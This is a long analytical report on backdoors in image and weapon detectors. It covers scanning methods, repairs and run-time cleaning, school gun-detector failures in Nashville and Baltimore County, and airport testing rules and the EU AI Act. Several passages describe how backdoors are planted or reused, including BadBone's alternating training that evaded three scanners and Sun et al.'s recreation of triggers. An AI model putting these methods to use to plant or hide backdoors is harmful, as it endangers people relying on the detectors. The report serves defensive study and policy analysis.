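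Swapping two of a network's internal units, along with their connections, moves the weights but leaves the network's answers unchanged, so two networks trained from different random starting points can also be hard to compare weight by weight. Sorting the weights by size before comparing them raised AUC from 54 to 87 per cent on a set of small digit classifiers, but lowered it from 100 to 80 per cent on one group of TrojAI models, whose units were already in the same order because the models came from the same pretrained network. Whoever runs the scanner therefore needs to know how a model was made to decide whether to sort its weights.

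A customer who wants to check one gun detector with weight analysis needs dozens of similar models, some with known backdoors, to train the analysis on. The result is only a probability that the detector has a backdoor, so a supplier accused on that evidence could reasonably ask to see the trigger.

### Trigger inversion

The second method tries to produce the trigger. It starts with clean pictures and a blank patch, then adjusts the patch as if making an adversarial example, except that one patch has to work on many pictures:

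minimise, over the patch p, the average of loss(f(x + p), ŷ) + λ × size(p)

f(x + p) is the model's answer to picture x with the patch on it, and ŷ is the label under suspicion. The loss is small when the model gives that label. The second term penalises large patches, with λ setting how heavily. The program repeats the search for each label and compares the results. Any classifier will call a picture an umbrella if the patch is big enough to show an umbrella. If nine labels need a patch of about 2,000 pixels and the tenth needs only 150, the tenth probably has a backdoor.

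The search often produces scattered specks that fool the model but that no attacker planted. A team led by the research institute SRI developed TopoTrigger to address this. It penalises patches that fall into separate pieces and runs the search several times, each time favouring a result unlike the earlier ones. It measures each candidate's shape, colour and the number of labels it changes, and passes these figures to a classifier trained on known models. This kind of inversion also benefits from a large reference collection, with accuracy rising by about ten points for every tenfold increase in the number of known models.

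Reese and colleagues consider trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach in the competition, especially as models grew larger. Its main drawback is the amount of computation it needs. If a trigger affects only one class, the search may have to cover every pair of true and false labels, and a detector with 80 classes has 6,320 such pairs.

The search also depends on a guess about what the trigger looks like. A program looking for a compact patch is poorly suited to finding a colour filter. ODSCAN, the object-detector scanner mentioned in the previous section, uses inversion to look for a patch of solid colour. Its developers include members of TrojAI's Purdue University team. *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* reports tests of ODSCAN on backdoors that disrupted the whole scene, some of them with patterned triggers. ODSCAN classified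 every model as clean in all 12 combinations of attack, detector and image collection, and more than tripling the number of search steps didn't help.

### Shortcuts that nobody planted

A model can also learn to link a pattern to a wrong answer even if nobody has tampered with its training. If nearly every training picture of a cow shows grass, the model may treat grass as evidence of a cow. Reese and colleagues call these accidental weaknesses "natural trojans" and warn that an attacker could exploit them in the same way as planted ones.

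Natural trojans make a scanner's findings harder to interpret. If trigger inversion finds a small patch that makes a model with no planted trojan mislabel most pictures, it counts as a false alarm under the competition's rules, even though the patch works. Ordinary adversarial examples and model inaccuracy cause the same confusion. The testers tried to limit it by building models that were accurate and fairly resistant to adversarial examples, but false alarms remained a major problem, and the teams had to write extra filters to remove them. A scanner would probably raise more false alarms on commercial models not built this way.

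A customer deciding whether to install a detector may not need to know whether the flaw is deliberate, because it is a reason to reject or retrain the detector either way. The cause matters when the customer has to decide whether to trust the supplier's other products. A scanner can't determine whether the flaw is deliberate, and an investigator would need the training data or records of who handled it.

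### A backdoor that others can use

Sun, Agarwal and Kolter (2020) showed in *Poisoned Classifiers Are Not Only Backdoored, They Are Fundamentally Broken* that people other than the supplier who planted a backdoor can use it. If they have the model, they can make their own triggers, even without the original trigger or the training data.

Their method relies on a person inspecting altered images for signs of the trigger. Image changes that fool an ordinary classifier look like meaningless noise, so the researchers first made the classifier steadier by adding random noise to its input, cleaning the result with a second network and taking the most common answer over many repetitions. The strong changes needed to fool this steadier version contained visible blotches, often in the colours of the hidden trigger. A person then copied a blotch or its colour into a new patch. On several common kinds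 of backdoor, in classifiers of everyday photographs and in TrojAI models, these patches worked as well as the original trigger or better. The same procedure did not break clean classifiers, so the patches were not adversarial patterns that would fool any model.

Sun and colleagues studied only patches, so their conclusion that a secret backdoor does not exist is too broad. They acknowledge that their method doesn't apply directly to colour filters, warped images or reflections, and it also depends on someone's judgement about which blotches look suspicious. The narrower result is still serious for a weapons detector, because anyone who obtains a copy of the model could use a backdoor that a government or company put there for itself. The same pictures can also help a defender. In a user study, they helped people recognise poisoned classifiers.

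### Removing a backdoor

Throwing away an expensive model because a scanner flagged it is wasteful, particularly if the scanner may be wrong. From 2024 TrojAI therefore ran rounds in which teams tried to repair models. NIST scored the repairs with a measure called fidelity:

fidelity = share of the attack's success removed × share of normal accuracy kept

If a repair lowers the attack success rate from 100 to 20 per cent and accuracy from 90 to 81 per cent, its fidelity is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. The measure is convenient for ranking teams, but it can give the same score to repairs that differ in ways that matter to users. A repair that removes the backdoor completely but halves the accuracy scores 0.5, as does one that preserves accuracy but lets half of the attacks succeed. The first repair makes the detector useless in everyday operation, while the second leaves it dangerous only during an attack.

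Reese and colleagues report that the repairs reduced the threat but gave no assurance that a model was clean. This agrees with the retraining experiments on detectors in the previous section, where sometimes more than half of the disappearance attacks survived. Repairing every model as a precaution also makes clean models less accurate without any benefit.

### Cleaning each picture before detection

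A run-time defence leaves the backdoor in the model and tries to stop the trigger from reaching it. ODPure, by Zeng and colleagues, damages 45 copies of each picture, using 15 kinds of damage at three strengths, and then repairs them. It keeps an object only if roughly ten or more of the detections agree on it. Since an attacker might choose a trigger that survives this treatment, the team also tried a sticker of a Poké Ball, from the Pokémon games, and a plain white patch. The table shows attack success rates for a YOLOv5 detector on MS COCO.

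| Trigger | Misclassification, before and after ODPure | Disappearance, before and after ODPure |
|---|---|---|
| Chessboard | 94.6% / 1.5% | 99.9% / 25.4% |
| Poké Ball sticker | 95.4% / 31.1% | 99.5% / 26.2% |
| White patch | 95.0% / 62.3% | 96.1% / 56.4% |

The plain patch was harder to remove than the realistic sticker, apparently because it has no fine detail for the damage to destroy. The chessboard was also nearly twice as wide as the other two triggers, so the rows differ in trigger size as well as pattern. Even with the chessboard, a quarter of the disappearance attacks succeeded.

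ODPure takes about 15 seconds per picture on one graphics processor, so checking one frame a second from a single camera would require about 15 processors. It is more practical for reviewing stored pictures or rechecking a few selected frames, unless the faster repair networks that the team hopes to use work equally well.

### Counting boxes before the duplicates go

*Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* introduces DistScan, a method that checks a detector once, before anyone installs it. DistScan uses the many overlapping candidate boxes that the detector produces before discarding duplicates.

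During training, a detector learns how common each class is. If 10 per cent of the labelled objects in its training pictures were guns, roughly 10 per cent of its candidate boxes should be labelled as guns. Backdoor training changes these proportions, even on clean pictures. An attack that makes objects of one class disappear, for instance, lowers that class's share. DistScan, which needs neither the trigger nor the model's weights, runs clean pictures through the detector and counts the candidate boxes in each class. It flags the model if the proportions differ from those in the training data by more than a set threshold.

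DistScan averaged 97 per cent accuracy on 288 models, some of which had backdoors that affect whole scenes. That figure is somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose the threshold that gave the best accuracy on those same models. They also included only backdoors that almost completely disabled the detector when the trigger was present. On 18 further combinations, which included the *BadDet* attacks and two more detector designs, DistScan's average AUC was 87 per cent, compared with 58 per cent for ODSCAN. DistScan still makes too many errors for a customer to rely on it alone.

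The method is also sensitive to its confidence threshold. It ignores candidate boxes below a very low confidence, normally 0.0005. Doubling that threshold to 0.001 cut the method's accuracy for Faster R-CNN on MS COCO from 95 to 68 per cent. DistScan also needs to know how many objects of each class were in the training data. The model's supplier can provide these counts, but a dishonest supplier could falsify them to match the backdoored model.

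### A backdoor that waits for the customer

Many organisations adapt a general pretrained model to their own task, so the model they check on arrival is not quite the one they use. *BadBone* (Yang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a backdoor designed for this situation. The customer uses visual prompt learning, which leaves the network's weights unchanged and instead learns a border of coloured pixels to put around every picture. With the border added, the network's old labels stand for the customer's new ones, so a label for a kind of fish might now mean "truck".

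The attacker has to prepare for a border that the customer hasn't made yet, so the attack alternates between two steps. It first learns a border, as the customer will later do. Then it adjusts the network to give the attacker's label when both a border and the trigger are present, and correct labels otherwise. After two rounds, the network responds to borders that the customer makes independently.

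On a ResNet50 network adapted to CIFAR-10, the trigger produced the attacker's label 98.7 per cent of the time. In a test without any border, the trigger produced the attacker's label 0.10 per cent of the time on both a backdoored network and a clean one.

The team tried three methods of detecting backdoors and three of removing them. Neural Cleanse and ABS, which both search for a trigger, classified all six backdoored models as clean. MNTD, which is trained on examples of clean and backdoored models, nearly always detected the two based on a network called BiT but mostly missed the other four. Among the removal methods, NAD left the attack on ResNet50 as strong as before. D-BR ruined the model without removing the backdoor, while CLP removed it but cut accuracy on the customer's task from 78 to 52 per cent.

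Timing can't fully explain the passes. Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* attributes them to scans examining a model whose backdoor is still dormant, but according to Yang and colleagues, the three scanners checked the adapted model, with the border in place. Scanning after adaptation is sensible, but it wasn't enough in these tests.

The backdoor left some signs. The backdoored ResNet50 scored 72 per cent on its original task, four percentage points below the clean network, so a customer who compared it with the published figure might have noticed. Few customers would object to its higher score on the new task, which was 91 per cent against 52 for a clean network, because the attacker had already trained it on similar pictures.

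The attacker must know roughly what the customer will use the model for. When the team prepared the backdoor with photographs of faces and adapted the model to CIFAR-10, the trigger still worked 79 per cent of the time, but accuracy on ordinary pictures fell to 11.5 per cent, close to random guessing among ten classes. The customer must also match old labels to new ones as the supplier specifies. The experiments covered image classifiers, not object detectors, and Help Net Security reports no known case of the attack in a deployed system.

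## School gun detection: a missed pistol and a bag of crisps

Gun detectors in schools have already failed without anyone being known to have tried to fool them. Two failures in 2025 involved Omnilert's camera software, which sends a snapshot of any suspected gun to a human reviewer. In January it gave no alert for a pistol that a student fired in a Nashville school. In October it flagged a teenager holding a bag of crisps in Baltimore County, Maryland, and armed police handcuffed him and three friends. Both incidents led to lawsuits in 2026, and the claims in them remain unproven.

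### No alert in Nashville

On 22 January 2025, a 17-year-old student opened fire in the cafeteria of Antioch High School, killing a classmate, Josselin Corea Escalante, and then himself. *17 Seconds, 10 Shots, One Tweet*, from Campus Alert Archive's unofficial record of school emergency messages, puts the start at 11:09 a.m. and counts ten shots in about 17 seconds. The district had adopted Omnilert's gun detection software in 2023 for $1 million, according to the Nashville Scene. The software did not flag the student's pistol, so it sent reviewers nothing to check and played no part in raising the alarm.

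The district and the company explain the miss differently. A district spokesperson said the shooter was too far away, Axios reported in *Nashville reels after shooting at Antioch High School* (2025). Omnilert told WPLN News, a Nashville radio station, that the district had put the software on only about a quarter of the school's cameras. One was in the cafeteria but pointed at a different part of the room. The company also understands that the student kept the gun hidden until the shooting began. It says its software "did not malfunction in any way" and later detected police officers' drawn guns through the same cafeteria camera.

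If the gun was outside the camera's view, better software would not have helped, and the school needed more cameras or a different angle. If the gun was in view but far away, a sharper camera or a better detector might have found it. The system detected the officers' guns, which suggests that it was running, but not that it could have recognised one pistol at the shooter's distance.

Matthews (2026) reports in *What is Omnilalert?* that in May 2026 Antonyous Henin, a student wounded in the attack, sued Omnilert and the company that installed and maintained the system. He alleges that the software was operating but failed to identify the handgun before the first shot, and that Omnilert did not adequately disclose how much detection depends on camera placement, lighting, distance and visibility. The disclosure claim is about what customers were told, so it doesn't depend on whether the software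 worked as designed.

Even a correct alert might have come too late, because the system can give an early warning only if someone shows a gun well before using it. Human review of an alert at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County took one to two minutes, several times as long as the whole shooting in Nashville. If the gun in Nashville first became visible when the student began to fire, an alert reviewed at that speed could have helped police and ambulances respond but could not have prevented the shots.

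Nashville has since put Omnilert on more cameras and added walk-through screening from Evolv, a company that has faced consumer-protection action over its detection claims. NewsChannel 5's *No metal detectors were in place during the shooting at Antioch High* described the camera software as drawing a box around a possible "concealed firearm", but an ordinary camera can't see through a bag or clothing. The walk-through screening is meant to detect guns hidden in this way.

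### A cancelled alert in Baltimore County

On the evening of 20 October 2025, Taki Allen, then 16, was eating Doritos outside Kenwood High School while he and three friends waited for a ride home from football practice. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the official timeline.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert issued an alert for review |
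| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | Two district safety officials and a police liaison reviewed the alert and cancelled it |
| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct |
| 7:23 p.m. | The first officer arrived, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

The first police officer therefore arrived about 17 minutes after the reviewers had cancelled the alert. Under the district's procedure, its safety staff decided whether to call the police, and principals received alerts only for their information.

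The Baltimore Banner reports that the principal opened the alert from a text message, watched the video and enlarged the image. Maryland's Inspector General for Education investigated and found that zooming in on a phone could cause someone to overlook the cancellation message. The principal reported noticing the cancellation only after speaking to police, who by then had cleared the school grounds.

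The students' lawsuit makes further allegations, which no court has tested. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, in *Lawyers' Committee Files Lawsuit on Behalf of Black Students Detained and Searched* (2026), alleges that the software gave a 90 per cent probability that a gun was present, and that Omnilert's own staff also missed the error. *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun* (Simpson, 2026) reports that the complaint describes at least six police cars and eight officers, several with guns drawn. It says the officers ordered the four teenagers to their knees, handcuffed them and searched them. One officer allegedly said "It's the Omnilert" when the search found no weapon.

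The inspector general concluded that the software had reacted to the position, angle and movement of the student's hand, which held an object that stuck out slightly beyond the fingers. The popular description, that the software mistook a crisp packet for a gun, is a simplification because it leaves out the hand. A company spokesperson blamed the lighting on the bag and other problems with the image. Both explanations could be true, because a detector can combine a hand's position with the shape and shine of whatever it holds.

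Allen is Black, and his grandfather believes that racial bias played a part. The inspector general found no bias, reasoning that the software analyzes moving objects and does not use race or gender. That rules out race as a deliberate input, but a detector can still make more mistakes with some groups than others, for instance if dark skin and a dark object are harder to tell apart in poor light. The district would have to compare false-alarm rates between groups to test for this. Even if the detector were unbiased, that would not answer the grandfather's other question, whether the principal would have reported white students.

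The district's superintendent said the program "did what it was supposed to do", according to Government Technology. The district still retrained its administrators and police partners that November. On 7 November, another Omnilert alert brought police to Parkville High School in the same county. Hoodline's *False Alarm at Parkville High School Questions AI Security in Baltimore County* (2025) says that staff moved students while police searched the school, and that police found no weapon.

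### What limits a camera's view

The software can't detect a gun that is out of its cameras' view, and published detection rates usually apply only to guns that are in the picture. Suppose a detector reports 90 per cent of those guns but runs on only a quarter of a school's cameras. If a gun is equally likely to appear in each camera's view, and no two views overlap, the chance of an alert is 0.25 × 0.9, or 22.5 per cent. The chance is lower still if the person keeps the gun hidden most of the time.

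Distance reduces the detail available to the software. An object twice as far away appears half as wide and half as high, so it covers a quarter as many pixels. A pistol that fills 1,000 pixels near the camera would fill 250 at twice the distance and about 60 at four times the distance. With so few pixels, a pistol, a phone and a wallet can look much the same. Enlarging the picture afterwards doesn't restore the missing detail.

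The camera angle changes the outline that the detector has learned to recognise, and a hand or another person may cover part of the object. Poor light hides edges and adds grain, while a reflection can create an edge that the object doesn't have. A second camera viewing the area from another direction helps with these problems. A school can also find weak spots by checking each camera's picture at the times of day when people use the area, including after dark.

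Omnilert said after the Kenwood lawsuit that it sends reviewers anything that could be a firearm because "missing a real gun is the worst possible outcome", according to WCBM's *Students sue Baltimore Co. schools and AI company after bag of chips* (2026). That is a reasonable argument for a low reporting threshold if false alarms do little harm. If the alleged score of 90 per cent is right, the district would have needed a threshold above 90 per cent to prevent the Kenwood alert, which could also have suppressed alerts for many real guns.

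### Why most alerts are false

Guns are so rare in schools that even an accurate detector produces mostly false alerts. The following figures are assumed, not measured. Take 7,000 cameras, roughly the number that Baltimore County reported, running for 180 school days with one false alarm per 100,000 camera-days:

7,000 × 180 / 100,000 = 12.6 false alarms a year

If one gun comes into view that year and the detector has a 90 per cent chance of reporting it, the expected number of real alerts is 0.9. The real share of all alerts is then

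0.9 / (0.9 + 12.6) = 0.067, or about 7 per cent.

About 14 of every 15 alerts would be false. The table shows how this share changes with a higher threshold, which is assumed to halve false alarms but lower the detection rate to 80 per cent. The last row keeps the original threshold and adds reviewers who cancel 96 per cent of false alarms but also mistakenly cancel 5 per cent of real alerts.

| Assumed system | False alarms a year | Share of alerts that are real | Chance of missing the gun |
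|---|---|---|---|
| Original threshold | 12.6 | 7% | 10% |
| Higher threshold | 6.3 | 11% | 20% |
| Original threshold with human review | 0.5 | 63% | 14.5% |

Raising the threshold doubles the chance of missing the gun, yet nearly nine in ten alerts are still false. Human review makes alerts much more accurate than a higher threshold does, and it causes fewer additional missed guns.

Adding cameras makes it more likely that one will film a gun, but it also adds false alarms. The inspector general counted 9,500 cameras in Baltimore County. Under the same assumptions, they would produce 17.1 false alarms a year, and only 5 per cent of alerts would be real unless the extra cameras also filmed more guns.

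The county's actual system sent far more alerts than this example predicts. The Baltimore Banner reports that staff had received thousands since 2023. Even 2,000 over two years would be about 1,000 a year, some 75 times the example's figure. Before alerts reached staff, Omnilert's monitoring had filtered out 96 per cent of the objects its software flagged, according to the inspector general's finding reported by Matthews. If 2,000 alerts were the remaining 4 per cent, the software would have flagged about 50,000 objects.

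Fewer than 1 per cent of the forwarded alerts required staff to notify the police. The students' lawsuit cites this finding to allege that more than 99 per cent were false positives. As Matthews points out, that doesn't follow, because some alerts showed replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look. An alert for a realistic toy is useful even if nobody needs to call the police. A call to the police also doesn't prove that there was a gun, so the finding doesn't show how many detections were real.

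A score of 90 per cent is easy to misread for the same reason. Suppose half of the gun-like objects in a detector's training pictures were guns, and a certain combination of shape and hand position appeared nine times as often with guns as with other objects. The detector would learn to give that combination a score of 90 per cent. If only one in 10,000 gun-like objects at a school is a gun, the odds that an object with that combination is a gun are 9 to 9,999, a probability of about 0.09 per cent. A reviewer who sees "90 per cent" on the screen may think the object is almost certainly a gun, so the vendor should report how often the objects in past alerts with that score were guns.

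There is little evidence of successes. In Baltimore County's statement, councilman Julian Jones says officials showed him examples of Omnilert capturing information that "helped prevent bad outcomes", but the statement describes none of them. SecurityInfoWatch reports that a detection system in one district identified six real firearms, but its summary names neither the district nor the vendor. The detection of police guns in Nashville is a more specific example, though the account comes from the company and the shooting was already over. None of these sources gives a detection rate, which would require knowing how many guns appeared on camera but were not detected.

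### What human review can repair

In the final review at Kenwood, three people looked at the picture, saw no gun and correctly cancelled the alert within about two minutes. The company cites this as proof of the value of human review. But the complaint alleges that Omnilert's own reviewers had already looked at the same alert and passed it on without catching the error.

A correct decision also has to reach everyone who saw the original alert. Fifteen people received the alert at Kenwood, five from the school system and ten from the police. If each had a 5 per cent chance of overlooking a cancellation, independently of the others, the chance that at least one would overlook it would be 1 − 0.95¹⁵, or about 54 per cent. The inspector general recommended reviewing how many people receive alerts. Sending them only to those who must act would reduce this risk, but a principal who heard about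 a real gun later would have less time to protect students.

The inspector general also recommended that staff use Omnilert's app, so that everyone sees the alert in the same format, and that senior staff and police train twice a year. The investigators could not confirm that the original training had taken place because the district provided no attendance logs. Replacing the original picture with a large "cancelled" notice when an alert is cancelled would help even staff who had missed the training, because a principal zooming in on a phone could hardly overlook it.

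By the time officers set out, the call had become a report of a suspicious person with a weapon, with no mention that the only evidence was a cancelled alert. On the case page, Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *Omnilert*, the students' lawyers say they want dispatch systems to log cancellations automatically, dispatchers to check an alert's status before sending officers, and officers to know when a call began with an AI alert. These measures would have given police two more chances to stop the response at Kenwood. The students are also asking for damages and a court order barring the county from using such systems until it has adequate procedures.

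Reviewing alerts before raising an alarm takes time that a school may not have in a real attack. When Baltimore County adopted the software, Omnilert advertised that it could identify a gun, verify the detection and start locking doors and notifying police "in seconds". The district's reviewers needed one to two minutes. A school could lock its doors immediately and call the police only after review. This would save time and keep an unchecked alert from bringing armed officers, but the school would lock down for every false alarm. That may be tolerable at 12.6 false alarms a year across a whole district, but it would not be at 1,000.

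Human review could not have helped in Nashville, where the software raised no alert. In the table above, adding reviewers raised the chance of missing the gun from 10 to 14.5 per cent, because they sometimes cancel real alerts. Staff who watch live video or patrol the corridors can still notice a gun without an alert, unless the district cuts those jobs because it has bought the software.

### What an attacker could exploit

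Someone may be able to avoid detection just by hiding the gun. Omnilert says the student in Nashville kept the pistol out of sight until the shooting. A printed pattern meant to fool the software could matter only once a gun was in view, so hiding the gun is the simpler threat and the one a school should plan for first. Details of which cameras run the software are worth protecting, as they are for any other alarm system.

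A backdoor in a shared model, or an unauthorised change to its threshold, could affect every school that uses the model, while a badly aimed camera creates a gap in only one room. According to Matthews, Omnilert says it has deployed its system in more than 600 schools across 50 districts. Districts can ask the supplier to record changes to models and thresholds, and to repeat its tests after each update.

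A hoaxer could also try to use a false alarm to send armed police towards an innocent person, or cause so many that staff stop taking alerts seriously. A replica or other object that looks like a gun to people as well as to the software is more likely to get past human review than a patterned toy like the MIT turtle. At Kenwood, even a cancelled alert led to an armed response, so better handling of cancellations would also protect against some hoaxes. If one place produces repeated alerts, staff should find out why before anyone raises the threshold, since an attacker may want it raised.

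Neither incident shows how well Omnilert's software would resist a deliberate attack, because nobody is known to have altered an object, an image or the model. Nor do the incidents show how often the software fails in ordinary use. A district can count its false alarms, but it learns of a missed gun only if someone finds it another way.

Staged tests can fill part of that gap. A district could have authorised testers show inert replicas to each camera while the building is empty, and record how many the system reports. The number of tests matters, because a detector that misses one gun in ten has about a 4 per cent chance of passing 30 independent tests without a miss. With only five tests, that chance rises to 59 per cent. To learn how the software handles deliberate attacks, the district would also need specialists to try to fool it under controlled conditions and report their findings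 to the supplier.

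## What testing standards and laws require

Existing rules offer little help to an airport or school district that wants a detector to withstand deliberate manipulation. Only the EU's AI Act expressly requires such resistance, but that requirement doesn't apply until December 2027 and probably won't cover school gun detectors even then. Baggage software at EU airports must pass a laboratory test, but the test's requirements are confidential. In the United States, NIST's guidance on attacks is voluntary, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against false claims about a scanner but doesn't set a minimum performance standard.

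### The European test for baggage software

The European Civil Aviation Conference (ECAC), an organisation of 44 states, runs a joint laboratory programme for testing airport security equipment. ECAC's *CEP implements testing of APIDS and EVD* (2023) names five centres chosen to test automated prohibited item detection, software that finds weapons and other banned items in baggage scans. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2023/566* (2023) allows EU airports to install such software only if it has an "EU Stamp" or is waiting for one, and software that passes ECAC's test qualifies automatically. According to ECAC's *Common Evaluation Process (CEP) of security equipment*, approval and certification are up to each member state, not ECAC, although *Smiths Detection's automated prohibited items detector gains ECAC certification* (Bielby, 2026) describes the manufacturer's April 2026 pass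 as a certification.

The regulation also changed who has to look at a scan. A screener must still view every image from an ordinary X-ray machine, but software may check the images from an explosive detection system, which analyses materials automatically. A screener has to resolve every alarm the software raises, but if the software misses a knife, there may be no alarm and nobody may look at the image. X-Adv counts on human inspection, which the regulation requires for every image only on the ordinary machines.

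ECAC (2025) describes a full test as having three phases. A short scoping test shows whether the product is worth testing further. A detailed statistical test then determines whether it meets the standard. A final exploratory phase measures other things that may matter at an airport but doesn't affect the result. The manufacturer trains the test centre's staff beforehand but can't be present during the test.

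When only the detection software changes, the centre can run the new version on raw scans recorded during an earlier full test of the same hardware. This avoids packing and scanning all the bags again, but an object designed to fool the new version can't be in scans made before that version existed. If someone had planted a backdoor in the update, the software would pass if the old scans didn't contain the trigger. Results also don't expire, so a product stays on ECAC's list until its standard becomes obsolete, even if researchers publish a better attack.

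### Whether the test includes manipulation

ECAC's public descriptions of the test don't mention adversarial objects, poisoned training data or backdoors. The confidential requirements might, so it is unknown whether a detector has to withstand any of them. They are confidential because, under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015), measures containing sensitive security information have to be adopted separately.

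The public rules are stricter for explosives than for weapons. An explosive detection system must find explosives whatever their shape, position or orientation, and raise an alarm at anything that prevents it from detecting them. Software for prohibited items only has to "be able to detect" them and raise an alarm. The European Commission left the other requirements to three standards, whose details are in a separate decision. An obstruction alarm would help against a shielded weapon, and many commercial products have one for very dense areas. But it would not necessarily help against an attack like X-Adv, which leaves the blade visible in the scan.

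Tests with deliberately designed objects would fit well into the exploratory phase, because centres could learn from them before anyone had agreed on a pass mark. ECAC lists the measurements made in this phase for seven kinds of equipment, such as scanning time for body scanners, but the list does not include prohibited item software. TNO, one of the five centres, has relevant expertise, since its researchers designed the video overlay that hid vehicles from a detector. A country can also set requirements beyond the common standard. Passenger Terminal Today reports that the Dutch authorities tested Smiths Detection's software against additional national requirements before approving it.

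### What a buyer can find out

In July 2026 the ECAC (2026) list contained software for detecting prohibited items from two developers, SeeTrue and Smiths Detection, both at Standard 1. It specifies the scanners, software versions and baggage trays, because a result is valid only for the exact configuration tested. This is a sensible precaution, given how much accuracy detectors can lose on an unfamiliar scanner. The list gives no detection or false-alarm rates. National authorities receive the full reports on products that pass, while manufacturers get a spoken summary that uses codes for the test items. Products that fail are left off the list, so readers can't tell them from products that were never submitted.

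Suppliers publish little about how well their products perform. CASRA's *Report on Commercial AI Systems* (2023), a Swiss research centre's survey of ten suppliers, gives numerical detection rates for only two, and these aren't comparable because each supplier used its own test items. The EU Global Threats programme's *AI-powered Weapons Detection in X-ray and CT Scanning Systems* (2026) still describes suppliers' claims as difficult to verify independently. It calls for clearer testing standards that keep up with changes in arms trafficking, such as the growing trade in gun parts. Buyers therefore can't compare products even on ordinary bags, and none of this evidence concerns adversarial attacks.

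CASRA found that none of the suppliers planned to let its software learn while in use. That limits the risk of data poisoning, because a passenger couldn't gradually retrain a detector by sending bags through it. But most suppliers use feedback from airports to prepare updates, so an attacker who could falsify that feedback might still influence a later version.

### How well public benchmarks match the test

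Researchers outside the programme have to use public collections of scans. In the Durham University study *Seeing Through the Data*, Isaac-Medina, Yucer and colleagues trained six object detectors on three of the most widely used collections, OPIXray, SIXray and PIDray. They describe ECAC's test as possibly the first internationally recognised performance standard for object detection software.

The best average scores look high, at 91.5 mAP on OPIXray and 93.2 on the part of SIXray the study used. But on PIDray, the detector with the best average did much worse on guns than on wrenches. In the study, a test image is "easy" if it contains one prohibited item, "hard" if it contains several, and "hidden" if someone deliberately concealed the item among other belongings.

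| PIDray test images | All 12 classes (mAP) | Guns (AP) | Wrenches (AP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90.6 | 50.6 | 98.8 |
| Hard | 89.6 | 57.9 | 98.7 |
| Hidden | 76.5 | 75.6 | 99.0 |

The other five detectors scored between 9 and 33 for guns in the easy images. A buyer who saw only the 90.6 would not suspect this, which is another reason to test each critical class separately. Unexpectedly, guns were easiest to detect in the hidden images. The study's size measurements may explain why. The typical gun in the easy and hard images covered more than twice as many pixels as in the training images, while in the hidden images it was nearly the same size. If so, the scores reflect how closely the test images resembled the training images more than how well the guns were concealed.

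Isaac-Medina and colleagues also found that the items detectors missed tended to be smaller than average, and they recommend analysing results class by class. Their study can't show whether a good benchmark score predicts a pass in ECAC's test, because ECAC's test items are secret. The scans also differ, since all three collections contain flat X-ray images, while the two products on ECAC's list run on computed tomography (CT) scanners, which build a three-dimensional image.

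The benchmarks, like the published part of ECAC's test, don't include model-based attacks. The hidden images in PIDray come closest, but the people who packed those bags hid items among other objects rather than exploiting a particular detector's weaknesses.

### Article 15 of the AI Act

The AI Act is much more explicit. Under the European Commission's *Article 15*, high-risk AI systems must be accurate, robust and secure throughout their lifetime. The article treats accidental failures separately from deliberate attacks. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) makes the same distinction, drawing on the machine-learning literature. Paragraph 4 requires systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, which would include those caused by bad lighting or a worn scanner. Paragraph 5 requires them to resist attempts by "unauthorised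 third parties" to exploit weaknesses and change their outputs or performance.

Paragraph 5 names most of the attacks described in earlier sections. Protection must include, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, adversarial examples, flaws in the model itself and "model poisoning", which corrupts a pretrained component. A printed pattern, an altered label or a backdoor in a downloaded network would each fall under one of these. The phrase "unauthorised third parties" fits a smuggler or a dishonest labeller better than a company that plants a backdoor in the detector it sells, although other duties in the Act could still apply to that company.

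Article 15 requires protection appropriate to the circumstances and risks, but doesn't specify how strong it must be. If a printed pattern hides a gun from one detector in 5 per cent of attempts and from another in 50 per cent, the article has no threshold for passing the first and failing the second. The European Commission has to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. Until those exist, a regulator would have to rely on expert opinion in each case.

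Suppliers must state accuracy in the instructions for use, and Article 13 of the Act also requires them to state the levels of robustness and cybersecurity they have tested. If two suppliers used similar tests, a customer could therefore compare their detectors' resistance to attack before the public could.

### Which detectors the Act reaches

Article 15 applies only to high-risk systems, which the Act defines in two annexes. Annex III lists sensitive uses of AI, and Annex I lists product laws, such as those for machinery and medical devices.

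School gun detection probably isn't high-risk under Annex III. The National Law Review lists education and law enforcement among the annex's fields, but the annex covers only particular uses within each field. In education, these are admissions, grading, deciding what level of education someone should receive, and watching for cheating in tests. The law-enforcement uses include lie detectors, judging the reliability of evidence, and predicting whether someone will offend. Neither list includes gun detection. The software could be high-risk if it also identified people by their faces, since Annex III covers many biometric systems, or if it protected certain critical infrastructure, such as an electricity supply. No court has yet ruled on the question.

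A supplier could therefore sell school gun detectors in the EU without having to meet Article 15, even though a mistake can send armed police to a child. The omission is easier to understand for the software alone, which only reports objects, than for the whole system, where a report can lead to a search or an arrest.

Airport baggage software falls under separate rules. The Act lists the EU's aviation security law in section B of Annex I, and most of the Act, including Article 15, does not apply directly to products covered by that section. Instead, the Commission must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes new technical rules for airport security equipment. Those rules could require protection against adversarial objects, but the requirement would probably become part of the confidential standards, so the public might never learn how strict it was.

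The Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. It would not cover the vehicle detectors in RAND's and TNO's experiments if only armed forces used them. If a company also sells a product to the police or to private security firms, the Act covers those uses, but Article 15 applies only if the product is high-risk.

Even the systems that the article does cover have more time to comply. Their obligations were due to begin on 2 August 2026. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 August 2028 for AI built into products under section A of Annex I. Neither date affects baggage detectors.

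### Voluntary guidance and misleading claims in the United States

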